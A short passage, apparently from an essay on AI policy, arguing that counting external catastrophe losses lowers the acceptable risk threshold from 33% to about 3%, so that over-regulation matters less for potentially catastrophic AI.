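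The 33% threshold is based only on the companies' own losses. If a disaster also caused everyone else losses worth ten times the prize, the same comparison would favour safe development at any risk above 3%. Over-regulation is therefore a much smaller worry for AI that could cause a catastrophe than for an ordinary product whose failure mainly hurts its maker.
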